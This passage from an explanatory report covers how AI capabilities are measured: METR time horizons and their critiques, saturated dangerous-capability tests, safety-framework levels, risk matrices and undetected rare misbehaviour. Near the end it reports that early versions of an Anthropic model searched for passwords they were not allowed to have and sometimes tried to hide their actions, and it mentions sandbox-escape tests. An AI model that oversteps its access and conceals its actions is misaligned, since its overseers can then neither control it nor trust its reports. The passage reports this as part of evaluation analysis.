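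Researchers can also get warning of a jump by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of the task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that the size of this shift depends on the amount of training data. Researchers can use the shift to predict when later models will have the ability without fine-tuning. To do this for a dangerous ability, they would have to train a model to have it and keep that model secure.

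Signs inside a model may also help predict when it will acquire an ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models and watched for a component that forms before the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The component predicted when each model would acquire the ability, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run. But in an artificial language that made the component useful for something else, it gave false alarms in all ten models that could never acquire the ability. Combining it with a sign in the models' behaviour removed the false alarms. Howe already knew how the ability worked, and evaluators can't assume they will know this for an ability such as planning a cyberattack.

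All these forecasts also depend on how people use the model. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once prompts told them to work step by step. A trend based on the older prompts would not have predicted this improvement, however finely evaluators had scored the answers.

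## METR's time horizon and the return of a ceiling

A percentage score stops at 100, but the time people need for a task has no upper limit. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, therefore measures AI models' abilities in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

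A two-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing tasks that take people two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. The model usually finishes those tasks several times faster than people do.

### How METR fits a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time a task takes humans. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can. They get the same instructions as the models, and a program usually checks whether the result is correct. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two successful attempts take one hour and four hours, the human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.5.

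Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits this curve to its results:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)).

Here σ is the logistic function and t is the task's human time. METR chooses h and β for each model to make its actual results as probable as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same curve but estimates difficulty from the models' scores, while METR uses the time people take.

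In an invented example, a model tries 20 tasks at each of four lengths.

| Human time | Successes out of 20 | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 | 90% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 13 | 65% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 35% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 10% | 11% |

The best-fitting curve has a slope (β) of 1.02 and crosses 50% at two hours (h). It crosses 80% at h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 31 minutes.

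The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 80 seconds, although the shortest task in the example takes 15 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very diverse tasks at every length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

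An agent with a 50% success rate also rarely has a 50% chance on each task. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Only five tasks of 16 hours or more

The time a task takes a person has no upper limit, but a task suite can only include tasks up to some length. METR's original suite consisted mostly of tasks that took people eight hours or less. METR enlarged it to 228 tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Only five of the tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported its horizon as "at least 16 hours", although the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours and so included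 values well below 16. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

In the invented example, the measurement goes wrong near the limit when a stronger model tries the same 80 tasks. The model passes 20 of the 15-minute tasks, 19 of the one-hour tasks, 17 of the four-hour tasks and 13 of the 16-hour tasks. Because it passes more than half of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the data.

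| Results of the stronger model | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As above | 29 hours |
| Two more successes on 16-hour tasks | 57 hours |
| One more success on a one-hour task | 24 hours |

Two extra successes nearly double the horizon in this suite, which has 20 tasks at the top length, compared with METR's five tasks of 16 hours or more. If the model passed every task, no finite horizon would fit best, just as no finite ability best fits a score of 100%.

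In the last row, the model does better but its horizon falls. Clipping and rounding can hide an improvement, but they never turn it into a decline. The horizon falls here because the failure on a one-hour task had made the curve slope gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Without that failure, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter one.

The same thing happens with real results. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Barry also tried a version in which all models share one slope. With the slope held fixed, an extra success can only raise the horizon. This version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other curve tested.

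Barry's other checks show that the horizon of Opus 4.6 depended heavily on a few tasks. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which test machine-learning research and on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Across all the reasonable curves Barry fitted, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The horizons of older models, which were further below the length of the suite's longest tasks, varied less.

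### The update of November 20, 2026

METR's remedy was to add longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

The new tasks raised the limit partly by relying on less exact human times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most human times in the new suite are estimates, not timed attempts. Barry found that 80% of such estimates in the older suite were within a factor of four of the time people needed. For a single timed attempt, the factor was about three. By the same calculation, the average of four successful attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.65.

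METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that enlarging the task suite in January had also slightly changed the quantity METR was estimating. A horizon depends on both the model and the tasks, so when both change, part of the difference between two horizons may come from the tasks.

METR also added tasks that no program can mark. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's staff judge whether they could use them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

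These verdicts are ordered grades with only a few levels, like the answers to a Likert item. They show that the models have improved, but a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be measured in hours or used to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR therefore has an unbounded measure, the time horizon, for work that a program can check, but relies on grades for the rest.

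### Whether every doubling is the same step

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, so every doubling has the same height. Going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like as much progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's formula also treats all doublings equally, since each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, β × ln 2.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on METR's data for 26 models and 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, which could have any increasing shape but had to be the same for all models:

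log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t).

Here α is the model's ability. A second version, an item-response model, also gave each task its own difficulty, which could differ from the difficulty predicted by how long humans take on it. Tasks of the same family, such as several variants of one puzzle, could be harder or easier together.

In both versions, f was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Suppose a model passes 48% of 3-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks. An upgrade that adds five points to both moves its horizon from under 3 minutes to over 30, though the model has barely improved. Between 30 minutes and 5 hours, the same tenfold rise requires a much larger gain in ability.

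Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions of their curve on held-out groups of tasks, and both predicted success better than METR's shared-slope curve on all twelve measures they tried. The advantage came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, the three curves nearly coincide. The finding therefore changes the estimated horizons of GPT-4-era models more than those of recent models.

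It also depends less on the choice of link function than the distances in the Epoch index do. Two tasks that are equally hard for every model stay equally hard however we recode difficulty. A different link could bend the straight parts of f, but it could make the nearly flat part rise a lot only by stretching a very small difference enormously.

Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities α from their item-response model to fit METR's chart. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), better than the new model's own horizons did. Forcing f to be straight had distorted the conversion into minutes but barely changed the estimate of general success on the suite. The published horizons may therefore be good measures of ability expressed in the wrong unit, minutes. But α is measured in equal steps of log-odds, the kind of unit Lewis objected to in the Epoch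 index.

No one can check the shape of f beyond the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian draw a hypothetical curve with another flat stretch after one day, which METR's formula would not reveal. If there is one, horizons will rise sharply as models reach it, for the same reason they did between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

How long a task takes humans predicts model success well across METR's software tasks, but tasks of the same length still differ a lot in how hard they are for models. If the outcomes of repeated attempts were independent given a task's length, METR's curve would imply that a model passes every time or fails every time on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened on 83%.

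Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that this spread makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. On this account, the published horizons describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but a user who needs 80% reliability will also meet the hard ones. Barry's alternative curves instead raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Because reasonable methods disagree this much, the 80% horizon is a poor basis for deciding what to delegate. Moss adds that the correction would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole trend without changing its slope.

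The choice of curve matters less for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. It also tried a curve in which the probability of success decays exponentially with human time, P = e^(−λt). The models ranked almost identically under the two curves, and their horizons were of the same order of magnitude.

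### Errors in the human times

A time horizon is only as accurate as the task times used to calculate it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard version.

The tasks with the longest recorded human times probably include many whose times are too long by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Barry's rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Deliberately clipping all human times at eight hours lowered those horizons by only 10% to 15%.

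Failed attempts have the opposite effect. METR leaves them out because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gives up after ten hours, the task would probably have taken them longer than that, and dropping the attempt discards this information. Long tasks then look shorter than they are, because only the times of successful attempts remain. In November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

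ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

If every recorded time is 2.3 times too long, so is every horizon, and the ratio between any two horizons stays the same, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time changes only if the ratio of recorded to true time varies with task length. If the true time is proportional to the recorded time raised to the power k, true horizons double every 3.6/k months. With k = 0.9, long tasks become shorter relative to short ones, and the doubling time is 4.0 months.

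This kind of error is quite possible. If METR's best testers tended to take the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the published data and has asked METR for more.

### What critics reject and METR defends

Lewis's objection to the Epoch index would apply to hours too, even if tasks were timed perfectly. An hour does not necessarily represent the same amount of capability at every point on the scale. Lewis also points out that any success rate at a task such as making a scientific breakthrough would be transformative. But a model that succeeded once in a hundred attempts would have a 50% horizon far below the length of that task.

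A related objection is that the exponential growth may come from how tasks are distributed across human completion times. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks at 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, and so on through ten lengths, and a model passes every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. Each extra 10 percentage points then doubles the horizon, so a steady rise in the percentage becomes an exponential rise in hours. The conversion does have this effect, but that doesn't explain away the data. Many benchmarks cover too narrow a range of human times for the conversion to work, and on some kinds of task human time hardly predicts success. Nguyen and Fithian also note that the horizons are fitted without using release dates, so the steady trend over the years is observed rather than built into the fit.

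In December 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Kwa conceded that the true value could just as well be 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Horizons for tasks that require using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

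Kwa defends the long-run trend. Because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, errors of a factor of two in single horizons hardly affect the slope. Kwa estimated that horizons double every six to seven months, which would bring them to one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. More recent figures, 27 hours in November 2026 and a doubling every 3.6 months, would move that date up to about September 2027.

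The slope may also differ outside METR's suite. The writer and investor Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. By Faisal's account, models had 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Those estimates convert scores on the Epoch index into horizons and are not METR's own measurements. A constant gap would be compatible with Kwa's defence, but Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

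For safety judgements, the time horizon is strongest as evidence that ability on checkable software work is rising fast, which holds in every re-analysis of METR's data. It is weaker evidence that a particular model is below some threshold in hours, especially when that threshold is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

### The price of longer tasks

An open-ended unit lets evaluators replace an exhausted set of tasks without starting a new scale. METR can chart a 2019 model with a horizon of seconds alongside a 2026 model with a horizon of more than a day, and people outside the field can understand both figures. To keep measuring new models this way, METR needs tasks longer than the current horizon and people who can finish them.

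A longer task also has to be more than a collection of independent short ones. METR treats solving a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Real projects that last months usually involve colleagues and managers, but METR's tasks don't. Kwa writes that it is therefore unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. It might describe an AI that can replace an employee who gets regular feedback, or one that can do the whole project unaided. Human completion time also can't be measured for a task that no person can complete.

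Longer horizons require longer tasks, which are more expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, and the tasks would then need to be 320 hours long. Having two people attempt each of 50 such tasks would take 32,000 hours. Each attempt would last eight working weeks, during which the horizon would grow by about 40% more.

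## Dangerous-capability tests that models pass in full

METR needs longer tasks to keep measuring progress. The same problem is more urgent for AI developers, because they use tests to decide which safeguards a new model needs. Many of these are rule-out tests. The developer chooses tasks that any model with a certain dangerous ability would pass, and concludes that a model that fails them lacks the ability. For example, a model that can't solve beginners' exercises in computer security can't break into a bank's computer systems by itself.

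Developers report the results in system cards, which they publish with new models. Most of the tests for catastrophic risks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 are rule-out tests. Others are rule-in tests, which are harder and give evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. One set of virology tasks serves both purposes. A score below 50% places a model below Anthropic's lower threshold for biology, and a score above 80% is evidence that the model has crossed it. If the score is in between, more testing is needed.

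Passing a rule-out test doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Many students can solve beginners' security exercises, but very few of them could steal money from a bank.

### What a fail and a pass are worth

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and a model with that ability would pass their test 95% of the time. How much they learn from the result depends on how often models without the ability pass.

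| Chance that a model without the ability passes | Probability of the ability after a fail | Probability of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 80% |
| 50% | 4% | 45% |
| 90% | 18% | 31% |

As models improve in general, more of the harmless ones pass, and lower rows of the table apply to the test. In the last row, a pass barely changes the evaluators' estimate of whether the model is dangerous. They know that its ability is above the level needed to pass, but not whether it is above the danger threshold.

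A fail is strong evidence only if a dangerous model would pass, which depends on how well the testers bring out what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of machine-learning code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard software and 427 times faster with an experimental version. A low score can also have less obvious causes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better on a test of attacks on the Firefox browser after the testers removed the two most promising bugs. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised those bugs but couldn't exploit them, and had more success when it had to explore the others.

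### The scores of two Anthropic models

When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, its policy set upper thresholds for AI research and biology. A model would cross the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the second if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. The policy set no formal threshold for cyberattacks. The table gives some of the scores for both models, with the marks Anthropic uses to interpret them.

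| Domain | Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Speeding up low-level code, standard software | 190× | 399× | 300×, about 40 hours of expert work |
| AI research | Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34× | 52× | 4×, about 4 to 8 hours |
| AI research | Writing a compiler for a new programming language, complex cases | 66% | 77% | 90%, about 40 hours |
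| AI research | Small research projects | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Biology | Virology questions with images | 48% | 57% | 22%, the experts' average |
| Cyber | Cybench, a set of security competition challenges | about 100%, with 30 attempts each | 100%, on every attempt | none |
| Cyber | CyberGym, reproducing known flaws in real software | 66% | 83% | none |

Anthropic calls most of its automated tests saturated, including some on which models can still score higher. Models have reached the highest possible score on Cybench, but Opus 4.6 got fewer than half of the virology questions right. That was still more than twice the experts' average, so the virology test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, though it can still show which of two models knows more virology. Anthropic also listed CyberGym as saturated when Opus 4.6 scored 66%, and Mythos Preview later scored 83%.

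The Cybench result for Opus 4.6 also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a challenge 15% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts, so a model can get a nearly perfect score even if most of its attempts fail. A score based on single attempts would have been further below the maximum.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic stopped reporting AI research tasks scored from 0 to 1 because recent models all did about equally well on them. It kept the tasks it describes as unbounded, although one of them, the compiler test, has a maximum score of 100%. A speedup has no maximum, but Anthropic's conversion from speedup to human effort stops at 300 times, which it equates to 40 hours of work. Nobody has worked out how many hours a 399-times speedup would represent. The conclusions evaluators can draw from the score are therefore clipped at 40 hours, much less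 time than a researcher's job lasts.

### Surveys, expert trials and judgement

Most of Anthropic's AI research tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a staff survey to place Opus 4.6 below the threshold. It asked 16 technical employees whether three months of improvements to the surrounding software would make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each of them either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities. Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

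The clarifications may well have been right, but Anthropic reports no similar check on the 11 who said no. Questioning only those who said yes can lower the count but not raise it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing safeguards, but that its system for making such decisions had broken down and now relied on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions".

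By April, Anthropic had adopted a new version of its policy, which puts less weight on rule-out tests and more on an overall assessment of risk. A model now crosses the threshold for AI research by replacing all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or by roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic didn't question them further this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

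Anthropic also used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to check whether progress had sped up. Its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. That range includes the twofold speedup that would matter, and few of the benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely on the index. Anthropic concluded from interviews with the people involved that human research had caused the acceleration, but it can't publish the details. It also argued that making staff more productive doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Employees estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that effect.

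Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly because staff had used it every day and it didn't seem close to replacing them. Anthropic calls this an informed judgement whose basis is hard to make clear to outsiders. It gives examples of failures, such as a tutorial in which the model's user kept finding factual errors after twice asking for a check. These examples are useful evidence of the model's weaknesses, but outsiders can't use them to calculate how far below the threshold it is.

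For biology, Anthropic could still use a trial with people. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Experts checked the protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail, and fewer errors indicated a more helpful model.

| Model the participants used | Average number of critical errors |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 |
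| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

The groups had between two and four days, which may explain some of the differences. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign, but in February it lowered the limit to 1.8. Mythos Preview's average is below the old limit but well above the new one. Anthropic published the new limit before it gave its staff any version of Mythos Preview, so it can't have been reacting to this result. The lower limit also makes sense, because a protocol with four fatal errors doesn't work. Still, a reader who saw only the verdict would not know that it depended on the choice of limit.

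More than a dozen experts also rated how much Mythos Preview would help someone cause a catastrophe, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4, which stands for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have treated a 4 from a third of the experts as a meaningful signal that the model could help create novel weapons. Unlike the automated tests, this scale can still register higher capability, and the median and the share of 4s can be used without assuming that the grades are equally spaced.

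For cyberattacks, Anthropic moved to real software, giving the models known crashes in Firefox 147 and asking them to turn these into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Opus 4.6 had previously managed this twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it reliably. In outside tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network but failed a simulation of an industrial control environment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated computer environment). Those failures give a rough upper limit on its ability, which a perfect score on Cybench can't provide.

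Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview generally, largely because of these results, although its policy didn't require this. It was the most cautious decision of the spring, and it concerned the one domain without a formal threshold, where the standard tests had already stopped being informative.

Those standard tests could mislead outsiders. Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gives two reasons for the confusion. Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and scores on many benchmarks were so close to the maximum that they couldn't show how much better the later version was at developing attacks.

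### Comparisons with earlier models

Anthropic has since judged several models by comparing them with other models. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview and that catastrophic risk therefore remained low with its current safeguards. In July, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5 posed no more biological or chemical risk than Claude Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8.

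Such comparisons are sensible when tests no longer relate to a fixed threshold, but if Anthropic misjudged the first model, the mistake carries over to its assessment of every later one. The comparisons also require tests that can still separate the two models, so Anthropic has kept adding harder ones. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, which included ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, ExploitGym and Firefox 147.

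In July, OpenAI could still rule out "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, because the company said GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra found vulnerabilities and pieces of attacks but couldn't carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets without human help. This kind of test had stopped working by September, when OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that, with suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

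### Why safety frameworks use levels

"Critical" is one of a few named levels in OpenAI's safety framework. The tests first turn an ability into scores. The developer then uses the scores and other evidence to assign a level, which is a second kind of rounding.

Some rounding is unavoidable because, even if danger varies continuously, a developer can only release a model, add safeguards or hold the model back. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if the model is dangerous. They are then worth adding whenever the probability of danger is above 1/20, or 5%. In the table of passes and fails, a fail on the test that harmless models rarely pass lowers the probability to 2%, so the developer can do without safeguards. With the same initial probability, a fail on the test that nearly every model passes still leaves it at 18%, so the developer should add safeguards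 whatever the result.

Readers can't tell from a level alone how far a model is from the next level. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna at the same "High" level for cybersecurity, so the level doesn't show any differences in capability between them. Critical is the highest level, so a much more capable successor to Astra could only be rated Critical again.

Risk levels can also change for reasons other than ability. By September Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It had explained in its August risk report that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic had mainly become less sure that the models were safe, but someone who saw only the new label might think that they had become more dangerous.

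Publishing the scores alongside the level restores some of this information by showing how close each result was to the cutoff. Opus 4.6 passed the test on small research projects with a score of 0.612, barely above the limit of 0.6. It solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 difficult programming problems, just short of the 22.5 that Anthropic had set for a lower threshold, so it failed that test despite passing most of the tests for the higher threshold.

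Developers can also add a warning level below the dangerous one. Google DeepMind (2024) defined Critical Capability Levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm, and planned tests to detect when a model was approaching them. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. Google DeepMind has since added Tracked Capability Levels. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

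The gap between these levels should depend on the speed of progress. Suppose a developer tests its models every two months and needs four months to build new safeguards. A model might cross the warning level just after a test, so the warning level must be at least six months of progress below the critical one. If progress becomes twice as fast, the gap must be twice as wide. To set the gap, the developer needs to know the distances between abilities, which a ranking of models can't provide.

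### When a smaller risk gets a higher rating

Rounding a single quantity creates ties but never reverses an order. Risk usually combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and rounding each separately can reverse the order of two risks. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed this problem for risk matrices, the tables many organisations use to turn ratings of frequency and severity into priorities.

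In this invented matrix, each hazard has a yearly probability and a loss.

| | Loss under $10 million | Loss of $10–100 million | Loss over $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| Probability 10–50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Probability under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

Four hazards show what can go wrong. The expected loss is the probability times the loss.

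| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $900 million | $81 million | Medium |
| B | 55% | $12 million | $6.6 million | High |
| C | 9% | $95 million | $8.6 million | Low |
| D | 11% | $11 million | $1.2 million | Medium |

B gets the highest rating, although A's expected loss is 12 times as large. C gets the lowest rating, although it is a larger risk than B. A and D are both rated Medium, although A's expected loss is 67 times D's. The top loss category has no upper limit, so A would still be rated Medium if its loss were $900 billion.

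Reversals like these can happen only when one hazard is more likely and the other more severe, because this matrix never gives a lower rating to a hazard that is at least as high on both. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's theorem on when a matrix can agree with the underlying numbers. If every High risk is to be larger than every Low one, a High cell can't share a side with a Low cell. Hazards just across a shared side from each other would have almost the same expected loss, but the loss changes along the side, so a Low hazard near the end with greater losses would exceed a High hazard near the other end. The invented matrix meets this condition and still ranks C below B, so the condition isn't enough to prevent reversals.

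Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends risk matrices because they encourage discussion and help people set priorities consistently. He thinks the discussion can matter more than the rating. This is a good reason to use a matrix in a meeting, but not to trust how it ranks a rare, catastrophic hazard against a common, mild one.

An AI model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still pose more risk. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far and also as probably its greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as its predecessor but each incident does 50 times the damage, the expected damage is five times as large, and ranking the two models by how often they misbehave would wrongly rate the new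 one as safer.

### Assuming that the model is dangerous

A developer could argue that saturated tests do no harm if it applies the safeguards for models above a threshold whenever it can't show that a model is below it, because the exact score then no longer matters. Anthropic does this in part. Its policy requires a report on sabotage risk for models above the threshold for AI research, and it prepared one for Opus 4.6 although it believed that the model was below. For Mythos Preview, it wrote that whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less load-bearing" when the necessary safeguards are already in place.

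This works well when the safeguards exist and are strong enough for any model that might pass the tests. In June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic lifts the relevant ones in Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. How far the model is above a threshold for misuse matters less if the public can't use the ability. The safeguards also restrict people with harmless purposes, such as biologists who are not among the partners.

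Assuming the worst doesn't work if nobody has designed the safeguards for the next level. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, its policy had a still higher threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI development, but Anthropic had not yet worked out detailed commitments for that level beyond security against theft. Anthropic also didn't assume that the model had reached the upper biology threshold. Its automated tests could no longer rule that out, but it concluded from trials and expert opinion that the model didn't need the stronger safeguards.

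Safeguards that are adequate just above a threshold may fail far above it. A filter that stops a model from giving dangerous instructions might not contain a model that can escape a sandbox on its own. If both models get full marks, the developer can't tell from the tests which kind of model it has.

The developer can also avoid the assumption by redefining the dangerous level. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic did this for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" people make such weapons, while the new one applies only to models that can replace scarce, world-class experts. Anthropic had a reason to change it, since almost any useful model significantly helps its users in some sense. But the new threshold is harder to meet, as Mowshowitz points out, so a model that would have needed safeguards under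 the old one may not need them now.

Safeguards added at public release also do not protect against risks from earlier use inside the company. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview in February, after a 24-hour review. In internal testing and use, early versions took reckless actions, such as searching for passwords they were not supposed to have, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic later acknowledged that when it first let its staff use these versions, it did not know how risky they were.

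## Rates of misbehaviour observed as zero

Early versions of Mythos Preview tried to hide their actions in rare cases, and a short test can easily miss behaviour that rare. Suppose one model misbehaves once in a thousand uses and another once in a million. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 trials is about 90.5% (0.999¹⁰⁰) for the first model and 99.99% for the second, so an evaluator will probably record 0 out of 100 for both. Over ten million uses, the first would misbehave about 10,000 times and the second about 10 times.

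Because of this floor effect, finding no misbehaviour does little to tell the two models apart. An evaluator who thought both rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher rate a probability of 47.5% after seeing no misbehaviour.

### The rule of three

A clean result does set an upper limit on the rate. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

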